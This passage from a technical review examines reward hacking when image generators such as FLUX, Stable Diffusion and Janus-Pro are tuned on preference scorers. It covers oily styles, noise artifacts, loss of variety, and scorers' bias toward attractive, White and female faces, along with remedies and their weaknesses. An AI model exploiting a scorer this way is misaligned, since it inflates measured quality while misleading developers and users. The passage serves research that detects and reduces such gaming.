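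The winning generator's style also shifted. The researchers describe its pictures as having vivid colours, high contrast and finer detail, and raters liked them. The people it generated also became more alike. The researchers used a classifier with four skin-tone categories to measure how far these people were from an even split, and the distance grew from 0.567 to 0.659 after tuning on ImageReward alone. Adding a reward for an even split reduced the distance to 0.499 and kept most of the ImageReward gain.

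### Human ratings of tuned FLUX generators

A later comparison weakens the claim that score-only tuning is more robust. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory* included DanceGRPO in its human ratings of FLUX.1-dev generators tuned on HPSv2.1. Ten trained annotators, supervised by three experts, rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, with five annotators per prompt. The percentages below are the shares of ratings at the top level, "excellent".

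| Generator | Gradient from the scorer | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |

The three tuned generators have almost the same HPSv2.1 score, so the differences in realism don't come from one method raising the score further than the others. DanceGRPO, which doesn't use the scorer's gradients, was rated about as realistic as ReFL and less realistic than DRaFT-LV. This suggests that gradient access isn't the main cause of unrealistic pictures, because if it were, DanceGRPO should have done best. The researchers describe excessive gloss and bright highlights along edges in DanceGRPO's pictures.

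These percentages are small, and so are the differences between them. If all 2,500 ratings per generator were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 8.2% and 5.3%. But five people rating the same picture will often agree, which makes the gap less certain. The researchers were also promoting their own method, and they wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT but ran DanceGRPO with its official settings. The ratings show that score-only tuning can lead to an unrealistic style, but not that it is worse than gradient tuning in general.

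The three generators would also suit the compression test for invisible patterns because their scores are so close. If compression shrank the gains from ReFL and DRaFT-LV much more than DanceGRPO's, that would suggest the gradient had added fragile patterns.

### Oily pictures from DanceGRPO

Xue and colleagues had noticed a similar style. They report that generators tuned only on HPSv2.1 tend to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures, and that adding the plain CLIP score as a second reward makes the pictures look more natural. Because the two scores have different scales, they compute each picture's advantage separately for each reward and then add the results.

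Training FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372, but its CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. With CLIP as a second reward, HPSv2.1 reached only 0.343, but GenEval rose to 0.687. PickScore rose in both cases, so a developer who used it as the only held-out scorer would have missed the loss in accuracy.

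The same training helped a weaker generator. When Xue and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2.1 alone, its GenEval score rose from 0.421 to 0.521, and its CLIP score also rose. An old generator has obvious faults that a preference scorer can help correct. FLUX may have had fewer, so more of the possible gain would come from exaggeration. A method that looks safe on an old generator may therefore harm a newer one.

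Xue and colleagues also report that human artists consistently preferred tuned FLUX pictures to the originals on 240 prompts. This result is compatible with the low realism ratings in the other study, because people can prefer a glossier picture without finding it more realistic. The low ratings were also for a generator tuned on HPSv2.1 alone, while Xue and colleagues recommend using more than one reward.

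Visible noise after score-only tuning can come from the training procedure rather than from the scorer's preferences. DanceGRPO adds random noise during sampling so that the pictures in a group differ. When the noise setting was above 0.3 (on a different scale from the one in *Flow-GRPO*), the tuned generator sometimes produced noisy pictures. Xue and colleagues generate their evaluation pictures with a sampler that adds no noise, so the generator must have learned to produce the noise.

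An independent benchmark suggests that DanceGRPO also makes FLUX worse at following requests for a particular style. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) reports that DanceGRPO raised FLUX's overall score on UniGenBench, a broad test of how well pictures follow prompts, from 61.59 to 66.06, but lowered its style score from 84.60 to 76.00. A drop in the style score would be expected if the tuned generator makes everything glossy, even when the prompt asks for a pencil sketch.

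### Loss of quality and variety in Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues state that very little reward hacking occurred in their experiments, but this applies to training with a KL penalty. They also trained their flow-matching generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on scores alone, without the penalty, and the damage depended on the reward.

With GenEval as the reward, the generator's accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. The average rating from DeQA, a model that rates image quality, fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it, so the gain in accuracy didn't require the larger loss of quality. With a reward for legible text and no penalty, the rating fell to 3.66. Neither reward depends on how clean or attractive the picture is, so the generator could lose quality without losing reward.

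With PickScore as the reward, the quality ratings didn't fall, but all the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues note that PickScore overlaps with the quality measures they used, which probably explains why those measures showed no problem.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes reward hacking with PickScore as relatively minor. Its check combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a language model that scores images. All three score one picture at a time, so they can't detect that a generator keeps making the same picture. After Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, the average ImageReward score was 1.40, against 0.85 after training on GenEval. The higher score is compatible with the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw.

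Training on several rewards at once can lead a generator to exploit some of them early. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) combines CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 with GenEval2, a newer test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. It reports reward hacking on the first three scorers early in training. A moderate KL penalty reduced the hacking and improved the final GenEval2 score without lowering the final score on any other reward. The preference scores may be easier to raise, so a generator can spend the first part of training on style before it learns to place objects correctly.

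### Saturated colours and broken objects in Janus-Pro

Score-only tuning also works on generators that aren't diffusion models. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens chosen from a fixed set of visual building blocks. It can't adjust individual pixels directly, so it should be even less likely than a diffusion model to learn a faint pixel pattern, and its faults were easy to see.

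The researchers tried three rewards separately: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. HPSv2 produced bright backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and its own score began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 training steps. The other two rewards produced simple, less varied scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Combining HPSv2 with the detector improved the balance, but the colours stayed too strong.

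Structural errors such as duplicated limbs appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a sound picture with a flawed one. The share of pairs in which a scorer rated the sound picture higher ranged from 39% for MANIQA, an image-quality model, to 68% for ImageReward, counting a tie as half.

The two scorers fail in different ways, which the averages don't show. MANIQA scored the flawed picture higher in 122 pairs and the sound one higher in only 80, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and scored the sound one higher in 46 of the other 59. Training a generator on MANIQA might push it slightly towards broken objects, whereas training it on Grounding DINO would usually give it no signal about them.

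It's less clear that training caused the errors. Hong and colleagues' measure of structural soundness did not meaningfully increase during training under any of the rewards. This could mean the original generator already made many such errors and training failed to correct them.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. The model reads an instruction and answers whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of both answers:

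p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

A program automatically improves the instruction by collecting pictures that the model misjudged, asking a language model what went wrong, generating revised instructions and keeping those that work best. About 200 labelled pictures were enough. With the improved instruction, the model chose the sound picture in 80% of the test pairs, although this figure would be too high if some of the test pictures had also been used to improve the instruction.

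Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training setups. GPT-4o gave the two sizes of Janus-Pro the following average ratings on WISE, a test whose prompts require general knowledge.

| Training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

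Tuning on HPSv2 alone made the small model's pictures more realistic but the large model's less realistic. As with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, the stronger generator had more quality to lose. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism for both models but reduced aesthetics somewhat, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. They didn't report human ratings. The extra reward and the final judgement came from different vision-language models, which may still overlook some of the same errors.

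## How much depends on the scorer?

Generators tuned on different scorers have developed different faults, but most of those runs also differed in the generator, the training method and the length of training. To isolate the scorer's effect, researchers have to change only the scorer. Two groups have come close, and their results partly conflict.

### One training method, four scorers

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, trained faster versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their models, called latent consistency models, learn to jump from a noisy latent straight to the finished one, so they need two to four steps instead of about fifty. The jumps cost some quality, and the researchers used a scorer to win it back. Training minimised

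L = L_distil − β · E[ r(x, c) ]

The distillation loss, L_distil, is small when the model jumps to the same finished latent from two points on one of the original generator's denoising paths. This loss keeps the model near the original generator. The model makes the picture x in a single jump, and β sets the weight of the score. As in ReFL, tuning uses gradients through one call of the network.

Every run used the same original generator, the same web images and 10,000 training steps. Only the scorer and β changed, with β set to 1 for ImageReward and HPSv2.1, and 5 for PickScore and CLIPScore. At these ordinary weights, ImageReward produced visible high-frequency noise. The researchers raised β to extreme values for the other three scorers to see whether they would do the same, but none did. HPSv2.1 led to oversaturated colours and repeated copies of the objects in the prompt, PickScore to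 muted colours, and CLIPScore to pictures with the prompt's words painted into them.

The table gives results for pictures made in four steps. The HPSv2.1 column shows the average of the published scores for anime, photographs, concept art and paintings. FID compares the pictures with real photographs. Some runs also used a "latent scorer", explained below.

| Scorer used in training | Latent scorer | HPSv2.1 | FID |
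|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| CLIPScore | No | 27.5 | 19.22 |
| PickScore | No | 29.1 | 22.02 |
| PickScore | Yes | 24.0 | 16.27 |
| ImageReward | No | 31.7 | 42.69 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| HPSv2.1 | No | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 28.2 | 17.52 |
| Original generator, 50 steps | – | 25.1 | 12.66 |

The noisy ImageReward pictures score higher on HPSv2.1 than any others except those from the version tuned on HPSv2.1. A developer who used HPSv2.1 as the only held-out scorer would have chosen them over the original generator's pictures, even though their FID was more than double that of the untuned fast model. When the ImageReward version used four steps instead of two, its FID rose from 32.12 to 42.69, while its HPSv2.1 score rose slightly.

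### Scoring the latent instead of the picture

Li and colleagues put a second scorer between ImageReward and the generator to remove the noise. This latent scorer combines CLIP's text encoder with a new encoder that takes the latent without decoding it to pixels. They first trained the new encoder on image-text pairs, much as CLIP was trained.

During tuning, the latent scorer learns to imitate ImageReward. Each training step supplies three latents for a prompt: one from a real picture, one from the model, and one from a slowly updated copy of the model. For any two of them, i and j, the latent scorer's scores give a probability that i is better:

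P(i) = exp(rᵢ/τ) / ( exp(rᵢ/τ) + exp(rⱼ/τ) )

Here τ controls how sharply a difference in scores favours one latent. ImageReward's scores for the decoded pictures give a second probability, Q, and training moves P towards Q. The generator receives gradients only from the latent scorer, not from ImageReward.

The noise disappeared, and FID fell to 17.20, below that of the untuned fast model. This suggests that the noise came from following ImageReward's gradient directly. With the latent scorer in between, ImageReward could give grain a higher score only after it had appeared in a picture, as in score-only tuning. The latent scorer also keeps changing, so a pattern that exploits its current weights may soon stop working.

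But weaker tuning could explain part of the improvement. With the latent scorer added, the ImageReward version kept only about 58% of its HPSv2.1 gain over the untuned fast model. A run on ImageReward alone, with a smaller β and the same final HPSv2.1 score as that version, would show whether weaker tuning also avoids the noise. Li and colleagues' human ratings cover only versions without the latent scorer, so the evidence for cleaner pictures comes from FID and the published examples.

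### Does shrinking the picture hide the noise?

Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 fails to detect the noise because it shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. They show some of the noisy pictures at that size, where the noise is harder to see.

The arithmetic supports their claim. Their 768-pixel pictures can hold waves of up to 384 cycles across their width, but the scorer's 224-pixel copy can hold only 112. The copy has about 8.5% as many pixels as the picture (224²/768²). If the resizing smooths the picture properly, noise finer than 112 cycles across the width cannot affect HPSv2.1's score.

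But this doesn't explain why training on ImageReward produced the noise. ImageReward also shrinks pictures to 224 pixels, and its gradient passes back through the same resizing, so with proper smoothing it can't directly favour anything finer than 112 cycles either. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2.1 shrink pictures to the same size, and tuning on them produced no such noise even at extreme weights.

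The fine noise may be a by-product of adding a coarse pattern that raises the ImageReward score. The generator can't change pixels one at a time, so a weight change that adds the coarse pattern may also add fine grain. That grain wouldn't lower the score, and the distillation loss might be too weak to remove it.

The resizing might also let fine noise through. Li and colleagues give the size of the scorers' input but not the filter used to produce it. Some image libraries always smooth a picture when shrinking it, while others do so only on request. Plain bilinear resizing without smoothing computes each pixel of the copy from just four pixels of the original. A 768-pixel picture has about 12 original pixels for each one in the copy, so two thirds of them would have no effect on the score. The gradient would then fall on a regular grid of pixels. Fine waves could also appear as coarser ones.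 Sampled at 224 points, a wave of 300 cycles across the picture looks the same as one of 76.

Even this wouldn't explain why only ImageReward produced noise, unless its code resized pictures differently from the others'. ImageReward also has a different backbone. It builds on BLIP, while the other three build on CLIP, so the comparison is between one BLIP scorer and three related CLIP scorers. ImageReward's scores also vary over a wider range. In earlier tuning runs, its average rose by about 1.1, while HPSv2.1's rose by about 0.13 on its unscaled range. If Li and colleagues used the unscaled scores, a β of 1 would have given ImageReward several times as much influence as HPSv2.1. The extreme weights for the other scorers partly reduce this concern.

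CLIP scorers can lead to visible patterns too. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* reports grid-like artifacts after tuning a generator towards a "Cyberpunk" style with HPSv2.1. The researchers attribute the artifacts to the rarity of that word in HPSv2's training data, which made the style hard for the scorer to recognise. If they are right, whether a scorer causes visible patterns depends partly on the prompt.

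The high FID is another reason to doubt that shrinking hides everything. The classifier normally used for FID also shrinks pictures, to 299 pixels wide, which leaves room for at most 149 cycles across the width. If the noise had existed only at the finest scales, this shrinking should have removed most of it before FID was computed. Either some of the noise was coarser, or the pictures had also changed in other ways.

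A direct test would be to remove everything finer than 112 cycles from the noisy pictures and score them again with the same code as in training. If their ImageReward scores fell, the scorer had been responding to the fine noise, and if the scores didn't change, the noise was a by-product.

### A second comparison on a newer generator

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared scorers on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They used DRaFT to train a LoRA for 3,000 steps, passing the gradient through the last three of eight denoising steps. HPSv2 changed the pictures' tone but added little detail. PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour, and ImageReward changed almost nothing. Plain CLIP ruined the generator, cutting its score on GenEval, which tests for requested objects, from 0.69 to 0.13.

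In Li and colleagues' experiment, ImageReward produced the worst FID, while CLIPScore improved the pictures at its ordinary weight. The distillation loss, which plain DRaFT lacks, may explain CLIPScore's better result there, because it kept the model close to the original generator.

ImageReward probably had little effect in Ba and colleagues' experiment because tuning on it barely raised its score. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.955 to 1.056 when they tuned on ImageReward, but to 1.106 when they tuned on PickScore. The same learning rate and number of steps therefore don't change a generator equally with every scorer. A fairer comparison would stop each run when the generator had moved a set distance from the original, measured for example by KL divergence.

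The generator matters as well. Li and colleagues repeated their HPSv2.1 experiment with two other generators and had GPT-4o rate the pictures out of 10. The fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 7.11, against 6.45 for the original with 25 steps. The fast version of the stronger Stable Diffusion XL scored 7.64, slightly below the original's 7.83. The fast XL version used LoRA instead of full training, which may account for some of the difference.

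### Colours and textures

Researchers have described most of the scorers' biases by eye. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*, for example, gives no measurements for its claims about colour.

| Scorer | Colour and light | Texture and content |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | Saturated (Li and colleagues); reddish (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*) | Repeated objects (Li and colleagues); oily surfaces (Xue and colleagues) |
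| PickScore | Muted (Li and colleagues); purple (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*) | Smooth (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*); more detail (Ba and colleagues) |
| ImageReward | Overexposed (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*) | High-frequency noise (Li and colleagues); almost no change (Ba and colleagues) |
| CLIPScore | Underexposed (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*) | Words from the prompt (Li and colleagues) |

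Saturation is the best-supported entry, because Hong and colleagues also saw it after tuning Janus-Pro, a very different generator, on HPSv2. The reports on PickScore are harder to reconcile. A picture can be both muted and purple, but smoothness and detail conflict, so PickScore can't simply reward both. The effect may depend on what the original generator's pictures lacked. In Ba and colleagues' one measurement of the colour problem, their generator's score on GenEval's colour test fell from 0.80 to 0.74 after tuning on PickScore, meaning it more often gave objects the wrong colour.

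Ba and colleagues also argue that CLIP and BLIP scorers undervalue detail. They approximate a CLIP score as

score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

where I(t) is the amount of information in the prompt, I(v) the amount in the picture, and I(v;t) the amount they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them. If the picture contains 16 units in total, the score is 4/√64, or 0.5. If richer scenery raises the total to 25, the score falls to 0.4, although the picture still matches the prompt perfectly.

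One test of whether scorers penalize detail used language models to add detail to short prompts. The resulting pictures were more detailed, but their average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and their ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. Their HPSv2 and PickScore scores hardly changed. In another test, PickScore scored the detailed picture above an ordinary one in 75% of pairs and HPSv2 in 72%, but the detailed pictures also came from a newer generator, which may have raised their scores. These results suggest that CLIP and ImageReward score detailed pictures too low, but they give little reason to think that HPSv2 or PickScore favors plain ones.

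The company Krea reached a similar view while building FLUX.1 Krea, a generator meant to avoid the shiny, waxy "AI look". It found that the LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). Public preference datasets often introduced symmetry, soft texture and bland composition, according to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*. The release page for the open version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls oversaturated textures "a known issue" in the field. These companies were promoting a product, but the LAION predictor's preference for women also has independent support. *The Algorithmic Gaze* found that filtering a large web dataset with the predictor kept disproportionately many images whose captions mention women and removed images whose captions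 mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

### Faces

Text-to-image generators produce faces that people find more attractive than real ones, according to *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026). To show that preference tuning adds to this, researchers have to compare a generator's faces before and after tuning.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. After each pass through the training data, they rated 5,000 pictures with a network trained to predict attractiveness. The average rating rose for both generators, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. The spread of the ratings also shrank, but partly because many faces were already near the top of the network's scale. The results show a shift towards one type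 of face, but not whether the faces became nearly identical, because they didn't measure how closely individual faces resembled each other.

They then checked whether the scorers themselves give attractive faces higher scores. Starting from 100 portraits, they used an editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, such as blond hair, a double chin or attractiveness, and scored all 16,000 results with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference scorer (0.49). For ImageReward, attractiveness ranked fourth (0.30), and that correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a caption for each picture.

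Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with the scores from plain CLIP or the LAION predictor. HPSv2.1 and PickScore start from CLIP, so they probably acquired the preference for attractiveness from the human comparisons used to train them. An attribute could also score higher because the network edits it more cleanly, but HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs too, at 0.35 in each of two collections.

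In a small experiment, Mannering and colleagues traced the preference back to people. They told 47 participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs, and asked them to rank the faces in groups of four. Of the two real photographs in a group, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for aesthetic preference.

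This fits the differences between the scorers. Kirstain and colleagues' app for PickScore asked users which picture they preferred, while ImageReward's annotators judged pictures on set criteria such as fidelity. But ImageReward also has a different backbone and was trained on different pictures, so the instructions may not fully explain the result.

Scorers can also shift the race and gender of the people in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO, which raises a single picture's score by adjusting its starting noise without changing the generator's weights. They began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation, a classifier labelled the person as White in 89.2% of the initially non-White cases with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with plain CLIP. The classifier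 was itself a CLIP model, so hidden pixel patterns might have affected its labels, but the published examples show visibly different people.

PickScore instead raised the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Because ReNO doesn't train the generator, these figures show what the scorers favour, not how much a tuned generator would change.

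Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". Some of this bias comes from the training data. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets, then tested the scorers trained on them.

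### Is a style shift just obedience?

One could object that a generator that produces vivid colours and attractive faces is doing what people asked. Annotators chose such pictures, the scorer learned their choices, and the generator learned from the scorer. The annotators for HPSv2 were even told to put image quality ahead of matching the prompt. On this view, calling the result reward hacking only expresses a dislike of popular taste.

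The generator tuned on HPSv2.1 learned to make pictures that people find appealing. In Li and colleagues' human ratings, it did better on visual appeal than on overall preference or match to the prompt.

But annotators often disagree about which picture is better. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory* cites agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPSv2's dataset, where random choices would agree half the time. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular picture with the same probability p in every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

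p² + (1 − p)²

so an agreement rate of 59.7% implies a p of about 0.72. If the popular picture is always the more vivid one, 28% of choices still go to the duller one. A generator that reproduced the annotators' tastes would make some dull pictures, but one that maximises the score makes only vivid ones. Even a perfectly accurate scorer can therefore turn a modest majority taste into a uniform style. Krea makes a related point about merging tastes. If one user loves fashion photography and another minimalist drawings, a generator tuned on their combined choices may please neither.

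The scorer is also inaccurate at the scores that tuned generators reach. In the loss used to train preference scorers, the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring of two pictures is σ(d), where d is the gap between their scores. If HPSv2.1 uses the same scale as HPSv2, the average scores imply the predictions below, which are rough because the gap varies from picture to picture. Li and colleagues asked online workers which picture they preferred, using the same collection of 3,200 prompts.

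| Tuned on | Compared with | HPSv2.1 gap | Predicted preference | Actual preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Original generator, 50 steps | 2.4 | 92% | 59.4% |
| HPSv2.1 | Original generator, 50 steps | 8.9 | 99.99% | 57.1% |
| CLIPScore | Untuned fast model | 7.2 | 99.9% | 81.7% |
| HPSv2.1 | Untuned fast model | 13.7 | Over 99.99% | 69.0% |

Against both opponents, the version tuned on HPSv2.1 had a much larger score gap than the version tuned on CLIPScore but won fewer votes. The difference in votes was small against the original generator and substantial against the untuned fast model, though people never compared the two tuned versions directly. If the extra 6.5 points of HPSv2.1 had reflected human preferences, the version tuned on HPSv2.1 should have won more votes. The human ratings of FLUX are consistent with this, because all three tuned versions had higher HPSv2.1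 scores than the original but fewer "excellent" ratings overall.

The gap between score and votes could arise from extrapolation. Suppose the pictures in a dataset have colour saturations from 20 to 60 on a scale of 100, and annotators usually choose the more saturated of two. A scorer whose output rises up to 100 fits these choices, and so does one whose output peaks at 70. A tuned generator follows the annotators' expressed taste up to 60, but past that point it follows the scorer's extrapolation to pictures no annotator has judged. In a clear case of this, DRTune's average aesthetic score was above the highest rating in the predictor's training data.

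Developers could find where people stop agreeing with the scorer by saving the generator at intervals and having people compare each version's images with those from the version before. As long as people prefer the newer version, the style shift still follows their taste. If they stop preferring it while the score keeps rising, the generator is exploiting the scorer. The test needs enough viewers to detect small changes, and they should also judge how well the images match the prompt.

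Attractive faces complicate this division, because annotators really do prefer them and the scorer doesn't have to extrapolate to reward them. But a developer who uses the score to measure image quality is partly measuring how attractive the subject is. A generator can then raise its score by making the face more attractive without drawing it any better. This is reward hacking under the definition used here, even though the scorer has learned the annotators' choices correctly.

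The preference can also override the prompt, so that the image reflects the annotators' average taste instead of what the user asked for. Mannering and colleagues applied ReNO with HPSv2.1 to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For the generator PixArt-α, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic tuning, reports the same effect for prompts that request deliberately unconventional art. It reports that scorers penalise pictures that follow such prompts faithfully and rate historically significant artworks far below AI-generated images.

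## Which constraints and remedies work against which kind of exploitation?

Testing a remedy can reveal what caused a fault. If making a scorer less sensitive to small pixel changes stops a generator's pictures from deteriorating, those changes were probably the cause. If the pictures still turn glossy, the scorer probably rewards gloss itself. But almost any constraint also slows training, and a generator that has changed less will show fewer faults of every kind. A fair test therefore compares generators that have reached the same score, which few studies do.

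### Smoothing the scorer

Kim and Sim argue that reward hacking in gradient tuning works like an adversarial attack. On their account, the generator moves towards pictures where the scorer is *sharp*, meaning that a small pixel change alters the score a lot, and a scorer agrees with people best where it is flat. They measure sharpness as

S₁ = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ < ρ

Here δ is a pixel change, and its length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared values) must stay below ρ. S₁ is the score that an average picture would lose to the worst change of that size. Searching for the exact worst change is slow, so they take a single step against the gradient:

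S₁ ≈ E[ r(x) − r( x − ρ ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ ) ]

When ρ is small, this is roughly ρ times the average length of the gradient.

To test the idea, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked S₁ during training, using PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judges. S₁ had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so pictures with more fragile HPSv2 scores tended to score lower on both.

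These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Many things change together during training, so colour saturation might correlate with PickScore just as strongly. Kim and Sim also preferred the one-step version of S₁ because it correlated best with the held-out scores, and choosing a measure that way tends to inflate the correlation. A high S₁ also doesn't prove that a picture contains a hidden pattern, because the score could be steep around a visibly oversaturated picture too.

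Their remedy, reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning (RSA-FT), trains the generator on a slightly worsened version of each picture:

maximise E[ r( x(θ + ε) + δ, c ) ]

where δ = −ρ ∇ₓr/‖∇ₓr‖ changes the pixels and ε = −ρ_w ∇_θr/‖∇_θr‖ changes the generator's weights. Each update first finds the tiny changes to the pixels and weights that would lower the score fastest. It applies both, computes the training gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. For small ρ, the pixel part amounts to maximising

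r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

so the generator gets less credit for a high score in a steep region. The scorer itself needs no retraining, unlike the robust classifier that Kawar and colleagues built.

### Does smoothing stop an attack, or just improve training?

RSA-FT produced the largest gain when added to AlignProp, which passes the gradient through a random number of denoising steps. AlignProp's average ImageReward score on the HPSv2 test prompts rose from 0.032 to 0.528. The table gives the HPSv2.1 and PickScore results for all four gradient methods that Kim and Sim tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordered by HPSv2.1 score.

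| Tuning method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 35.57 | 21.92 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 |

With smoothing, HPSv2.1 scores rose further for every method, whereas one would expect them to fall if the generators had been gaining points from hidden patterns. Kim and Sim can explain the rise, since on their account a generator gets stuck in sharp regions and can score higher by avoiding them. But smoothing could produce the same scores simply by making training more effective.

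The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Among the tuned generators, PickScore almost always rises with HPSv2.1, with or without smoothing, and ReFL without smoothing beats AlignProp with smoothing on both scores. Only AlignProp without smoothing ended with a lower PickScore than the original generator, but it had gained only 1.4 points of HPSv2.1, which looks more like failed training than a successful attack. Smoothing may just have kept its gradients from exploding.

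Changing only the weights helped AlignProp slightly more (an HPSv2.1 score of 31.56) than changing only the pixels (30.98). Weight changes can alter layout and colour as well as fine texture, so their success isn't evidence of small pixel changes in particular.

The pixel change may also be too small to matter. Kim and Sim set the length of the whole change, ρ, to 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 picture changes each by about 0.003 levels out of 255. The scorer's gradient would have to vary extremely quickly for such a small shift to have an effect, and Kim and Sim report no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. They also tried other values of ρ with DRTune on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where the pixel change made little difference. The HPSv2.1 score was 31.31 without it and 31.20, 31.50 and 31.29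 with ρ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

Smoothing also doesn't reliably keep a generator close to the original. With RSA-FT, the distance between the tuned generator's pictures and the original's, measured by FID, fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

Kim and Sim evaluated the results mostly with other scorers, one of them closely related to HPSv2. They also ran a study with 17 people, which they describe as supporting evidence too small for firm conclusions. They saw fewer artifacts in pictures from generators tuned with RSA-FT. They did not test whether people could see the changes that smoothing removed, so their results support RSA-FT as a training method more than they support the claim that reward hacking is an attack with hidden patterns.

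Researchers could test this directly by stopping a smoothed and an unsmoothed run at the same HPSv2.1 score and compressing both sets of pictures, to see whether the unsmoothed generator's gain depends more on details that viewers can't see.

### Searching only the noise

Another approach leaves the generator's weights alone and searches for noise that leads to a high-scoring picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, did this for one picture at a time. Write z for all the noise that goes into a picture and M for the frozen generator. The search maximises

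r( M(z) )

by following the gradient with respect to z. They used a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 50 steps, and optimised that noise along with the starting noise. This made the search faster than optimising the starting noise alone. It also gives the search about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, some of which act late enough to affect fine detail.

A frozen generator can still be pushed to produce pictures it would not normally make. When Tang and colleagues rewarded average pixel brightness for the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white within 50 gradient steps.

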